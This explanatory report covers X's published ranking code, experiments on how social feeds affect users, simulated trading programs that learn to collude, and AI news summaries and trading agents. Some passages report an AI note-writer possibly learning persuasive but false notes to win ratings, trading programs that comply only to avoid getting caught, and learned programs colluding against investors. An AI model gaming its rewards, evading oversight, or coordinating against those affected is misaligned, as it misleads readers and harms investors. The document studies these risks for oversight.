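The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas (2025) examined 1.76 million notes and found that X had displayed fewer than one in ten. Many of the rest may not have deserved to be displayed. But the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group that X had sued, collected 283 misleading posts about the US election for which it judged that volunteers had written accurate notes. X wasn't displaying the notes on 74% of those posts. The group chose the posts itself, so the percentage may not be typical, but the scoring model makes this kind of failure likely because a note that is true but unwelcome to one side gets ratings like note B's.

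Since July 2025, X has let outside developers connect AI programs that write notes, in an attempt to increase the supply. People still rate the notes. There is some evidence that language models write notes well. Soham De and co-authors (2024) had a model combine several volunteers' notes into one, and participants preferred the result to the best existing note about three quarters of the time. Their preference doesn't establish that the combined notes were more accurate.

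Haiwen Li and co-authors (2025), some of whom worked at X, proposed training AI writers on the ratings their notes receive. They warned that a model might learn to write persuasive notes that are wrong, and that too many notes could overwhelm the volunteers. The first danger resembles the one Albanie and colleagues saw in feeds, because a model trained on ratings will learn whatever raises them. Requiring approval from both sides makes this harder but doesn't prevent it, since a confident tone and an official-looking source may impress both.

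### Does publication help people cheat?

The usual objection to publishing a ranking system is that spammers and propagandists will exploit it. X partly accepts this. Business Standard reports that X withheld the systems that use its Grok AI to predict whether a post breaks the rules, so that people can't use the details to get around them. *What's missing* notes that several severity cutoffs appear in the code only as the placeholder 9.99.

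X is right to treat filters differently from weights. If a filter blocks any post scoring above 0.8, a spammer who can run it can reword a post until it scores 0.79. Knowing that a copied link has a weight of 20 is less useful, because the spammer still has to make the model predict that readers will copy the link. If X trains the model on the activity of fake accounts, he might do that by having them copy links all day. The obvious defence is to detect the fake accounts, which X would need to do even if the weight were secret.

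Organised complaints are a similar risk. Antipov reports that X counts a negative reaction for ranking only if the person saw the post in the home feed, so a group that opens a post from a chat and reports it together should have little effect on its ranking. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* warns that these campaigns might still affect moderation or other systems outside the published formula.

Secrecy didn't protect Facebook from this sort of behaviour. Publishers and political parties found out what its 2018 formula rewarded by posting and watching the results. Publishing the weights reduces the advantage professionals have over ordinary users, who usually lack the resources to run such tests.

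The objection is stronger for Community Notes, where an attacker can calculate in advance how many ratings it would take to suppress a note. In simulations by Bao Tran Truong and co-authors (2025), 5% to 20% of raters could suppress helpful notes by rating strategically. The researchers could study this serious weakness because X had published the scoring method, and X can change the method in response. If the code had been secret, a determined group could still have found the weakness by trial and error, and outsiders would have found it much harder to prove.

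There is therefore a better case for publishing weights and scoring rules than for publishing filters. But to explain why one post ranked above another, an outsider also needs the trained model, the reader's history and the list of candidates at that moment. The EU fined X partly for denying researchers access to far less sensitive data than this. Everything the outsider uses must also come from the version running at the time, and X keeps changing the feed. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reports one such change.

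X could meet most of these requirements without publishing anyone's private history. It could give each reader a record of the scores in their own feed, with the version of the code and model that produced them. It could also let an independent auditor recalculate a sample of those scores on X's servers.

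## Experiments that measure what feeds do, 2022 onwards

Researchers measure how a feed affects its readers by giving people different feeds, or by comparing what one person would see under two ways of ranking. They can do this without examining the model, and even a complete record of the scores behind a feed would not show these effects.

### The users Twitter left out

The company that runs a feed can make the cleanest comparison because it can randomly assign users to different versions. When Twitter began ranking its home feed with machine learning in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the old feed, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021) compared this control group with a sample of users who had the ranked feed. Most of the team worked at Twitter.

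They counted how many people in each group saw posts from 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020, and calculated

amplification = (share of ranked group reached ÷ share of control group reached) − 1

If a party's posts reach 5% of the ranked group and 2% of the control group, its amplification is 150%. In six of the seven countries, ranking amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. In Canada, amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In Germany, there was no significant difference. Ranking generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones.

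When the team did the same calculation for individual politicians, it found no significant difference between parties. Both results can be true because politicians share audiences. Suppose two parties each have two politicians, all of whom reach the same 100 people on the chronological feed, and ranking doubles each politician's audience to 200. If one party's politicians still reach the same people as each other, the party reaches 200 people and its amplification is 100%. If the other party's politicians now reach two separate groups, the party reaches 400 people and its amplification is 300%, even though all four politicians gained equally.

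Random assignment makes it unlikely that differences between the users explain the result, but Twitter couldn't isolate the groups from each other. People with the chronological feed still saw posts that friends had found through ranking and passed on, so the true amplification was probably larger than measured. Twitter had also used differences between the groups to improve its ranking, so the ranking kept changing during the experiment. The counts don't explain why the model favoured some parties. It might have responded to how the parties wrote their posts or to how eagerly their followers replied.

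### Test accounts and donated feeds

Outsiders can't set aside 1% of a company's users as a control group, but they can set up automated accounts, give each a scripted history and record what the platform recommends. If two accounts differ only in what they have watched, a consistent difference in their recommendations must come from their viewing histories. This would directly test how quickly TikTok's feed narrows around sad videos. It can't show how a person would react, and the results depend heavily on the script.

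Muhammad Haroon and co-authors (2023) trained 100,000 accounts and found that YouTube recommended videos that matched the accounts' politics, especially to right-leaning accounts, and did so increasingly as the accounts followed its recommendations. Homa Hosseinmardi and co-authors (2024) had accounts copy real people's YouTube viewing, then either continue copying it or follow the recommendations. On average, the accounts that followed the recommendations watched less partisan videos than the people had chosen. The two findings are compatible, because a recommender can suggest videos that match a viewer's politics but are less partisan than the ones the viewer would choose.

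Researchers can also ask real users to share their feeds. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also fetched the ten latest posts from the accounts each person followed, shuffled the two lists together and asked the person about every post.

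The differences here are in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the answers normally vary. The political posts that Twitter's ranking chose expressed more hostility to the reader's opponents (0.24) and much more anger (0.75) than those in the chronological list. Readers felt worse about their opponents after reading them (0.17) and said they wanted them less (0.18), although for posts of all kinds they slightly preferred the ranked ones. Twitter's own tests had shown that people spent more time on the ranked feed, so time spent was a poor guide to which political posts they wanted.

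Milli and colleagues then reordered the posts in each person's feed by what the person had said they wanted. The new lists were less angry and less partisan, mainly because they contained fewer posts from the other side. They were less hostile towards the reader's own side, but hardly less hostile towards the reader's opponents. Asking people what they want may therefore give them a calmer feed that shows them less of what their opponents think. The exercise had only about twenty posts per person to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, so it couldn't show whether people would welcome civil posts from opponents if there were more of them.

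The chronological list is also an imperfect baseline, because people follow accounts that the ranking has shown them, so past ranking affects the list too. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users. The study covered two weeks in the same month that Platformer reported the boost to Elon Musk's posts, so the feed may not have been typical even of 2023.

### Facebook and Instagram without ranking

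To find out whether a feed changes people's opinions, researchers have to alter the feed for longer. Meta let outside academics do this during the 2020 US election. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and could not censor the findings. Participants consented, unlike those in Facebook's 2012 experiment on emotions.

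Andrew Guess and co-authors (2023) studied more than 20,000 users each of Facebook and Instagram. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, they randomly gave some users a chronological feed and left the rest with the usual algorithm. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) summarises the results. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook, the amount of uncivil content they saw fell by almost half, but the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds. Their political views, hostility to the other party, knowledge of the election and turnout didn't measurably change.

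Other experiments in the project also changed what people saw without detectably changing their attitudes. One removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds, and another cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) reports that cutting exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% had no measurable effect on attitudes.

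The three Facebook experiments published in 2023 found no measurable effect on hostility between parties, with all estimated effects below 0.03 standard deviations. Americans' hostility to the other party grew by about 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years, or slightly less than 0.03 a year, so the experiments could have missed an effect as large as a year of the national trend. They are good evidence against a dramatic change within a few months, but much weaker evidence about what a decade of use might do.

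### Emergency measures in the comparison group

After the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, a letter by Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues published in *Science* in September 2024, pointed out that Guess and co-authors had not reported these changes, which altered the control group's feed, the one that the chronological feed was being compared with.

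Using separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by around 24% in the months after the election. Guess and co-authors had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, or about 59 items for every 100. If the emergency measures lowered the algorithmic figure by 24%, it would have been roughly 78 without them (59 ÷ 0.76). The algorithmic feed would still have shown less untrustworthy content, but the difference would have been about half as large.

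The real correction could be bigger or smaller. The two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, and the measures overlapped with only part of the experiment. False claims may also have surged after the election, in which case the measures' effect was larger than 24%. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes 12 of the 63 measures, based on a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped write. One reduced a post's distribution in proportion to the probability, as estimated by software, that the post broke the rules, so a post with a 30% chance of being hate speech lost 30% of its reach. Meta withdrew another, aimed at claims of voter fraud, on 30 November, so the control group's feed changed again with more than three weeks of the experiment left.

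Guess and co-authors stand by their results, and they had warned that a different ranking system might have produced different ones. The criticism weakens their findings about what people saw more than their findings about attitudes. But Meta had temporarily restrained the algorithm they compared with the chronological feed, which may have made any effect on attitudes harder to find.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

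A chronological feed shows fewer uncivil posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, and people use it less. Because so much changes at once, effects in opposite directions could cancel out. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) instead varied exposure to one kind of post, without X's help.

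The researchers' browser extension intercepted each participant's X feed and sent it to a server, where a language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. A post that expressed at least four of them counted as hostile. For a randomly chosen group of participants, the server moved these posts far down the feed. In a parallel experiment, it inserted extra hostile posts taken from other participants' feeds. The process delayed the feed by about three seconds when someone first opened it.

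In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Americans completed the study, which consisted of three days of normal use and seven days of altered feeds. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 points warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 points colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate these differences with three years or more of the national trend in such feelings.

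The random assignment and the matching results in both directions are persuasive, but the estimates are imprecise. Plausible values for the first effect range from 0.15 to 4.06 points, so it could be close to zero. Participants also felt less angry and sad while reading a feed with fewer hostile posts, but these differences had disappeared by the final survey. Nobody knows how long the warmer feelings lasted.

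Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on engagement and suggest that any real effect would be small, but their data don't establish this. People who saw extra hostile posts reshared 1.07% of posts, compared with 0.52% in the control group. That difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, it is large enough for a company to notice.

This experiment measures the effect of hostile posts, regardless of how they got into the feed. It can't show how many of them X's algorithm adds. It is still more useful to a feed designer than a comparison with a chronological feed, because it identifies something specific to change.

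### Switching a feed on and switching it off

Guess and co-authors took the algorithm away from people who had been using it, often for years. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested both turning the algorithm off and turning it on. X let its users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, and about a quarter of the 4,965 Americans in the study were using the chronological one at the start. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to keep to it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023.

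The table gives the effects in standard deviations, compared with people who kept the feed they already had. Positive numbers mean more use of X or, for the political questions, more conservative or pro-Kremlin views.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engagement with X | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
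| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant except the last, and none of the effects of switching it off is. Among people who started with the chronological feed, 25% of those moved to the algorithmic feed thought the investigations into Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. The half of the experiment that tested switching off had about three times as many participants, so a lack of data doesn't explain why it found no significant effects.

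Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain this. Among participants who shared their account names, 11.7% of those moved from the chronological feed to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off didn't make people unfollow anyone, so someone who had followed an activist through the algorithm kept seeing that activist's posts in the chronological feed.

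The experiment shows that the algorithm changed whom people followed. It is weaker evidence that the new accounts changed people's opinions, because the researchers didn't assign those accounts at random. People had also chosen their original setting, and those who preferred a chronological feed may respond differently to new material. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they couldn't adjust for personality.

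In the feeds that the study's participants donated, X's algorithm raised the share of conservative posts from about 15% to 17% and cut news organisations' share from 27% to 11%. The posts it chose had nearly five times as many likes on average. The study can't show whether anyone at X wanted this result. A model trained only to predict engagement could produce the same pattern if conservative activists attracted more engagement. Huszár and colleagues found an advantage for the right before Musk bought the company, so his ownership can't be the whole explanation.

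### How the findings fit together

The direction of the switch could explain why Gauthier and colleagues found political effects where Guess and co-authors found none, but the platforms also differ. About 14% of what Facebook's control group saw in 2020 was political, compared with roughly half of the posts in the feeds that X's users donated. The questions differed too. Most Americans had firm opinions about the two parties by the autumn of 2020, but the war in Ukraine and the Trump investigations were newer, and people may have been easier to persuade about them.

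The two experiments on X are harder to reconcile. Piccardi and colleagues changed how people felt about the other party within a week, but Gauthier and colleagues found no such change after seven weeks. The most likely reason is that Piccardi and colleagues altered the feed more. Moving hostile posts down cut people's exposure to political hostility by 91%, while the chronological feed that Gauthier and colleagues tested still contained any hostile posts from followed accounts. Milli and colleagues found that ranked posts made readers feel worse about their political opponents, but they asked immediately after each post, and such reactions may fade.

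All these experiments could miss an effect that reaches everyone at once. When Facebook changed its ranking in 2018, political parties told the company that they had responded with more negative posts. Giving a few thousand people a different feed doesn't change what politicians write, so such posts would appear in chronological feeds too, and comparing those feeds with algorithmic ones would leave out that part of the algorithm's influence.

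### Findings that expire

*Nature* published the study by Gauthier and colleagues online on 18 February 2026, about four weeks after X released the code of its rebuilt feed. The findings about people's behaviour, such as their habit of keeping the accounts they follow, may still hold. But the study found that the old feed favoured conservative posts, and researchers would have to repeat the experiment to learn whether the new one does too.

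Repeating this work depends on access to the platforms. Only the company that runs a platform can maintain a control group like Twitter's. Meta had no partnership with researchers for the 2024 election comparable to the one in 2020, and when Bagchi and colleagues wrote their letter, Meta had not updated the data they used since 2022. Michael Wagner, whom the 2020 project appointed to observe its work, considered the studies rigorous but called the arrangement "independence by permission", according to Jackson.

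Researchers who work without a platform's permission have more difficulty checking which feed participants used and collecting data. Gauthier and colleagues had to rely mostly on participants to report whether they had kept to their assigned feed, and about 85% said they had. Browser extensions work on computers but can't easily access phone apps, and X's ban on scraping makes collecting its posts legally risky. European law now gives vetted researchers another way to get data, though it doesn't let them assign feeds at random.

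Even with good access, researchers need to know when the feed changes. Guess and co-authors registered their plans before the experiment began so that nobody could accuse them of picking convenient results afterwards. Companies don't register feed changes in advance, and Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company could improve its algorithm while it knows researchers are watching. They don't accuse Meta of doing this, but when they wrote, nearly four years after the election, the public still didn't know exactly when most of the 63 measures had started or stopped.

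## Trading algorithms that learn to collude, 2023 onwards

Researchers can't vary the stock market for a few trading firms the way they can vary the feed for a few thousand people, so economists use simulated markets to study how learning programs trade with one another. The best-known study of this kind is *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025), which first circulated in 2023. Its trading programs learned to compete less fiercely and so made higher profits, although they could not communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate.

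### Two traders and a price

Suppose two traders know that an asset priced at $100 will be worth $112 by the end of the day. Each unit they buy raises the price by $1, and both pay the final price. If each buys 4 units, the price reaches $108 and each makes 4 × $4 = $16. If each buys 3, the price reaches $106 and each makes 3 × $6 = $18. The table shows one trader's profit.

| | Other trader buys 3 | Other trader buys 4 |
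| --- | --- | --- |
| Buys 3 | $18 | $15 |
| Buys 4 | $20 | $16 |

Buying 4 pays more today whatever the other trader does, so competing traders both buy 4. If they trade a new asset every day, they can both earn more. Neither sees the other's order, but a price of $107 means that somebody bought 4. Each could buy 3 as long as yesterday's price was $106, and otherwise buy 4. A trader who breaks the pattern then gains $2 once and loses $2 on every later day. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy and have known since the 1980s that it can sustain collusion without communication.

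A program can find such a strategy by Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. It keeps a table with an estimate, Q, of the present and future profit from each action x in each situation s. After every trade it changes one entry:

new Q(s, x) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, x) + α × [π + ρ × max Q(s′, x′)]

Here π is the profit just made, s′ is the new situation, and the last term is the best estimate in that situation. The weight on new experience is α, and ρ is how much a dollar of profit next period is worth now. The program usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks one at random to explore, and does so less often over time.

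Let α be 0.1 and ρ be 0.95. After a price of $106, the program's estimate for buying 4 is 340. It buys 4, makes $20 and pushes the price to $107, where its best estimate is 320. The new estimate for buying 4 at $106 is 0.9 × 340 + 0.1 × (20 + 0.95 × 320) = 338.4. Although $20 is the highest profit in the table, the estimate falls because a price of $107 leads to lower profits on later days, which the program can learn without any concept of a rival.

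### Collusion by punishment

Dou and colleagues simulated a more complicated market. Each period, a new short-lived asset is traded, such as an option about to expire, and two programs are given its exact future value. Noise traders buy and sell at random. Another group, which might include pension funds hedging a risk, ignores news and buys more when the price is low. A market maker sees only the combined orders of the programs and noise traders, and sets the price using what it has learned from the last 10,000 periods.

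Each program chooses among 15 order sizes according to the asset's value, the previous asset's value and the previous price. Its table has 46,500 entries. Dou and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times, continuing until neither program's strategy had changed for a million periods. They measured collusion as

(actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (cartel profit − competitive profit)

so that 0 means full competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. In the two-trader example, an average profit of $17.50 would score 0.75. The programs beat the competitive level across a wide range of settings. In some of these they did almost as well as a full cartel, according to Hall (2024), in *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech by Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee.

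This costs other investors money. In the example, people who sell to the colluding traders get $106 instead of $108 for something worth $112. In the simulations, prices likewise moved further from true values and carried less information, and the market became less liquid.

When noise trading was low and many investors ignored news, the programs learned something close to the price-trigger strategy. Early on, large orders did well against a rival choosing at random. As exploration faded, both programs placed large orders and their profits fell. Occasional experiments then showed that small orders earned more after periods when the price had moved only moderately. Once both programs placed small orders, price moves stayed moderate, which kept small orders profitable. After a large move, both went back to large orders for a while, which punished whichever program had caused it. Dou and colleagues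 call this collusion through "artificial intelligence".

### Collusion by mistake

That strategy fails when noise traders move the price so much that a program can no longer tell from it what the other did. The programs still earned profits above the competitive level, for a reason Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity".

Suppose again that the two traders both buy 4, leaving future profits aside, and that noise traders are equally likely to buy or sell 20 units, which moves the price by $20. Buying 4 makes $16 on average, but each result is either a loss of $64 or a gain of $96. With α at 0.1, one loss cuts the program's estimate from 16 to 8. That is below the estimate of 15 for buying 3, so the program stops buying 4 and rarely gets the results that would correct the estimate. A gain raises the estimate to 24, but the program then keeps buying 4 and later results pull the estimate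 back towards 16, so overestimates are corrected more often than underestimates.

Bad luck also affects small orders, but less. The same shock would cut the estimate for buying 3 from 15 to 9, which is still above 8. Programs therefore tend to drift towards small orders without monitoring or punishing each other, and when both do so, they each make $18 on average.

### Explaining a strategy by disturbing it

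Changing the market and watching how the programs respond is more informative than reading one of these tables. A person could read all 46,500 numbers in it without learning why the program trades so cautiously. Dou and colleagues used theory to predict how each kind of collusion should react to such changes, and the simulations largely matched these predictions.

| Change to the market | Collusion by punishment | Collusion by mistake |
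| --- | --- | --- |
| Less noise trading | Increases | Decreases |
| Future profits count for more | Increases | Hardly changes |
| More informed programs | Decreases | Decreases |

The second row is particularly useful because changing ρ should affect collusion sustained by punishment but make little difference to a bias caused by past losses, which doesn't depend on any threat. Punishment deters only a program that gives weight to future profits. In the two-trader example, cheating pays if ρ is below 0.5.

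The response to a large price move is further evidence, since programs that use punishment switch to large orders afterwards. Emilio Calvano and co-authors ran a more direct test in 2020 with programs that set shop prices. When they forced one program to cut its price for a single period, its rival cut its price too, and then both gradually returned to high prices.

An overseer with a copy of a real trading program could run similar tests. But a program that doesn't punish may still not be competing, because it may be biased towards small orders. The overseer would also need to know how much a competitive program would trade. Researchers can calculate that amount from the equations in a simulation, but people would argue about it in a real market.

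### Market makers and a run on a fund

Collusion has also appeared in simulations where learning programs act as market makers. Jean-Edouard Colliard, Thierry Foucault and Stefano Lovo found that Q-learning market makers learned to protect themselves against better-informed customers, but charged more than the competitive price. The markup shrank as more of them competed. Rama Cont and Wei Xiong (2024) found collusion among market makers that learned with neural networks, so the problem isn't confined to programs that learn with simple tables.

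The same bias can hurt the programs that have it. *Ex Machina*, a working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues that the European Central Bank published in May 2026, simulates a mutual fund in which 30 investors choose whether to withdraw 1 each now or wait. The fund has to sell assets at a loss to pay those who leave, so each withdrawal hurts those who stay. A number between 0 and 1 measures the strength of the fund's investments. Above about 0.77, staying is the better choice on average even if everyone else withdraws.

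The researchers compared two versions of the fund with the same average return. One pays a steady return that depends on the strength of its investments. The other pays a high return with a probability equal to that strength, and otherwise pays nothing. Q-learning investors stayed in the steady fund when its investments were strong, but they all withdrew from the risky fund even when its investments were strong.

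If the risky fund has a strength of 0.8, staying is worth 1.6 on average when everyone stays and about 1.05 when the other 29 leave. Anand and colleagues gave new experience a weight of 0.1, so each default cuts a program's estimate of the value of staying by a tenth. It takes five defaults in a row to bring an estimate of 1.6 below the guaranteed 1 from withdrawing. Such a run is rare, but the programs trained for 500,000 rounds. Once everyone else has left, a single default brings an estimate of 1.05 below 1.

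*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary of this work, distinguishes the investors' behavior from collusion because they coordinate on an outcome that is bad for all of them. But the learning error is much the same as the one that raised the programs' profits in the noisy market. A firm that judged its program only by its profits might fix the error in the fund but not in the market.

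### How far the simulations reach

No one has confirmed a case of trading programs learning to collude in a real securities market. The closest field evidence comes from German petrol stations. Stephanie Assad and co-authors (2024) found that where two or three stations competed, profit margins rose only if all of them appeared to have adopted pricing software. This suggests collusion, but petrol stations post their prices publicly and have few local rivals, so the finding may not apply to securities markets.

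Training time is a serious objection. Dou and colleagues' programs took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one trade a second without a break, that would take about 230 days to nearly 1,600 years. Dou and colleagues reply that hedge funds often train such programs in simulated markets first, where a whole experiment can take only a few hours.

The reply creates another difficulty, because a firm that trains its program in-house doesn't train it against its real rivals. Nicolas Eschenbaum, Filip Mellgren and Philipp Zahn (2022) took pricing programs that had learned to collude and paired them with programs they hadn't trained against. Collusion consistently broke down unless the researchers restricted the strategies available to the programs. This is a strong reason to doubt that separately trained programs would punish one another effectively. It matters less for collusion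 by mistake, since a program that has learned to avoid large orders may avoid them whoever its rivals are.

The main experiments also had only two informed traders, and collusion weakened as their number grew. Real markets usually have more, though a few firms may dominate trading in a particular contract. It is unclear how many firms let reinforcement learning choose their trades. Hall cites a survey by the Dutch regulator, which found that firms trading with their own money mostly used simple statistical models, but most thought reinforcement learning was promising. In October 2025 Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at present, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

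### A law that looks for an agreement

US competition law prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Firms that merely adapt to one another's behaviour generally don't break it, so investigators look for communication or other evidence of a shared plan. In 1994 William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers in many Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between their buying and selling prices wide. Two years later the Justice Department sued 24 dealers and settled with them. Its evidence included taped telephone calls in which traders pressed others to follow the convention. Two Q-learning programs that learned to collude would not produce evidence of this kind. Laws against market manipulation, including spoofing, have a similar gap where they require intent.

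Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion", asking how there can be a secret agreement without an agreement, or wrongdoing without intent. This is a fair point about ordinary language, though changing the word would not help investors who get a worse price. Dou and colleagues concede that collusion by mistake might not count under the stricter definition used by Calvano and co-authors. Their own definition is based on results. Traders make more than competitive profits, and each could gain briefly at the others' expense by departing from the group's behaviour.

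Joseph Harrington proposed in 2018 that the law should prohibit certain kinds of pricing program, so that investigators would not have to look for an agreement. They can test a program to see whether it punishes rivals for competing, whereas they can't rerun a conversation between executives. His approach could work for trading programs that use price triggers. It is much less suited to a program that trades cautiously because it has lost money on large orders. A court would struggle to tell that program from a prudent one, and a rule against it might force firms to take bigger risks.

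### Hall's proposals

In his 2024 speech, Hall imagined a trading program called "Flo" that studies other traders' behaviour. He worried that it might collude, or learn that unstable markets are profitable and make a shock worse. He stressed that he was describing future risks. By November 2026 he was still warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Four days later, US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr also named collusion and manipulation among the risks of AI in markets, CNA reported.

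Hall wants firms to train these programs to follow the regulators' rule book, and to repeat the training so that the programs don't forget it. He also wants firms to test whether a program has learned to comply or only to avoid getting caught. These measures could help prevent manipulation, which the rules prohibit. They would do little about programs that collude without an agreement, because the rule book would have to prohibit that first.

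His second proposal is to test programs alongside others in a simulated market before they trade. Firms would look for conditions that make a program behave badly, including any hidden tendency to amplify shocks, and would repeat the tests as the program changed. These tests resemble the experiments of Dou and colleagues and would give an overseer similar knowledge. Programs that keep learning during the simulation might learn to collude there, so a firm should turn off learning before it tests for collusion. The firm would also need realistic rival programs, and competitors are unlikely to lend theirs.

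Hall argues most firmly that a manager who chooses a complex model over a simpler one is responsible for whatever the difference between them causes, and can't use the model's departure from its simplified explanation as an excuse. He also wants tight loss limits and a kill switch. These measures give managers good reason to prevent another Knight Capital, where the firm itself lost the money. But collusion makes money for the firm, so it wouldn't trigger a loss limit, and managers would have little reason to test for it unless a regulator required them to.

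## Language models that summarise news and place trades, 2023 onwards

The simulated traders that learned to collude worked only with numbers. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can also read a news story. It can summarise the story for a reader or buy or sell shares based on it, so the same misreading could misinform the reader or trigger a trade.

### Summaries in place of stories

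Summarising news stories, unlike arranging them in a feed, produces new text, which can contain errors that no journalist made. In December 2024, an iPhone feature that condensed several notifications into one showed users a claim, under the BBC's name, that Luigi Mangione had shot himself. Mangione, charged with murdering the head of a US health insurer, was alive and in custody. After further errors, Apple suspended the feature for news apps in January 2025.

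Assistants such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini can search for news articles and answer questions based on them. In October 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, published a study of these answers called *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same set of questions in 14 languages. Journalists rated about 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of opinion from fact.

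Reviewers found at least one significant problem in 45% of the language models' answers. Serious sourcing faults, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31%, and major inaccuracies affected 20%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing.

The 45% figure includes accurate answers with the wrong source, so it isn't the share of answers that were false. The one-in-five figure is closer to an ordinary error rate, and no newspaper would tolerate it. The raters worked for organisations that compete with the assistants for an audience, which may have made them strict about attribution. They also tested the versions available in spring 2025, which newer models have since replaced. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems had already fallen from 51% in an earlier test to 37% in this one.

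Sourcing errors matter because the source is the only explanation most readers can use. They can't inspect the model, but they can open the article and compare it with the answer, unless the link is missing or leads somewhere else. Few people seem to do this. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked a link in Google's AI summary on only 1% of visits to pages with such a summary.

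### From reading to trading

In 2023 Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Yuehua Tang tested whether ChatGPT could turn headlines into trading signals. They asked it to say whether each headline was good, bad or uncertain news for a company's share price, and to explain its answer in one sentence. They scored good news as 1, bad news as −1 and uncertain news as 0. The scores helped predict the next day's returns, especially for smaller companies, whose shares tend to cost more to trade.

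Lopez-Lira and Tang used headlines from after the end of the model's training data, because the model might otherwise have memorised what the share price did next. In later work they showed that language models can reproduce past economic figures and index levels, even when told not to use them. This undermines the standard practice of testing trading strategies on past data, since a language model tested on the markets of 2020 may be relying on memorised outcomes.

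In that study ChatGPT only produced scores, whereas an agent can also look things up, make calculations and send orders by itself. In 2025 the US broker Alpaca released software that lets a language model place orders in a customer's account, with real or simulated money. Zerodha, an Indian broker, released similar software the same year but left the commands for placing orders out of the version it hosts, so a model can use that version to analyse a customer's portfolio but not to trade.

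In October 2025 a company called Nof1 ran a contest, Alpha Arena, in which six language models each traded cryptocurrency derivatives with $10,000 of real money for about two and a half weeks. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained 22% and a DeepSeek model gained 5%. The other four lost between 31% and 63%, with OpenAI's GPT-5 losing the most. These results are poor evidence of skill, because each model had only one short run in one market and borrowed money magnified the effect of luck.

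Nof1's contest is more useful as an example of record-keeping. The models received market figures but no news, and had to supply a justification and an exit plan with each trade. While preparing the contest, Nof1 noticed that some models read price lists backwards, taking the newest price for the oldest. Someone who looked only at profits could easily miss this mistake, because a model that misreads prices can still make money for a while.

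### One order, step by step

Suppose an agent holds shares in Norvane, an invented drug company. A news site reports that a regulator "is considering" halting sales of Norvane's main drug, but the agent writes in its summary that the regulator has halted them. The agent rates the news at −0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1, though it would have rated an accurate summary at −0.2. The firm multiplies the rating by 10,000 shares to set the size of the trade, so the agent tries to sell 8,000 shares instead of 2,000. A limit of 5,000 shares per order, set outside the model, then blocks the sale.

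| Step | What the firm could record | What an overseer could learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The article arrives | Its full text, source and date | Whether the news was current and came from a known publisher |
| The model summarises it | The summary, the instructions and the model's version | That "is considering" became "has halted" |
| The model rates the news | The rating and any written reason | How the summary became a number |
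| A rule sets the order's size | The rule and its result | Why the order was for 8,000 shares |
| A limit checks the order | The limit and the rejection | That the limit worked |

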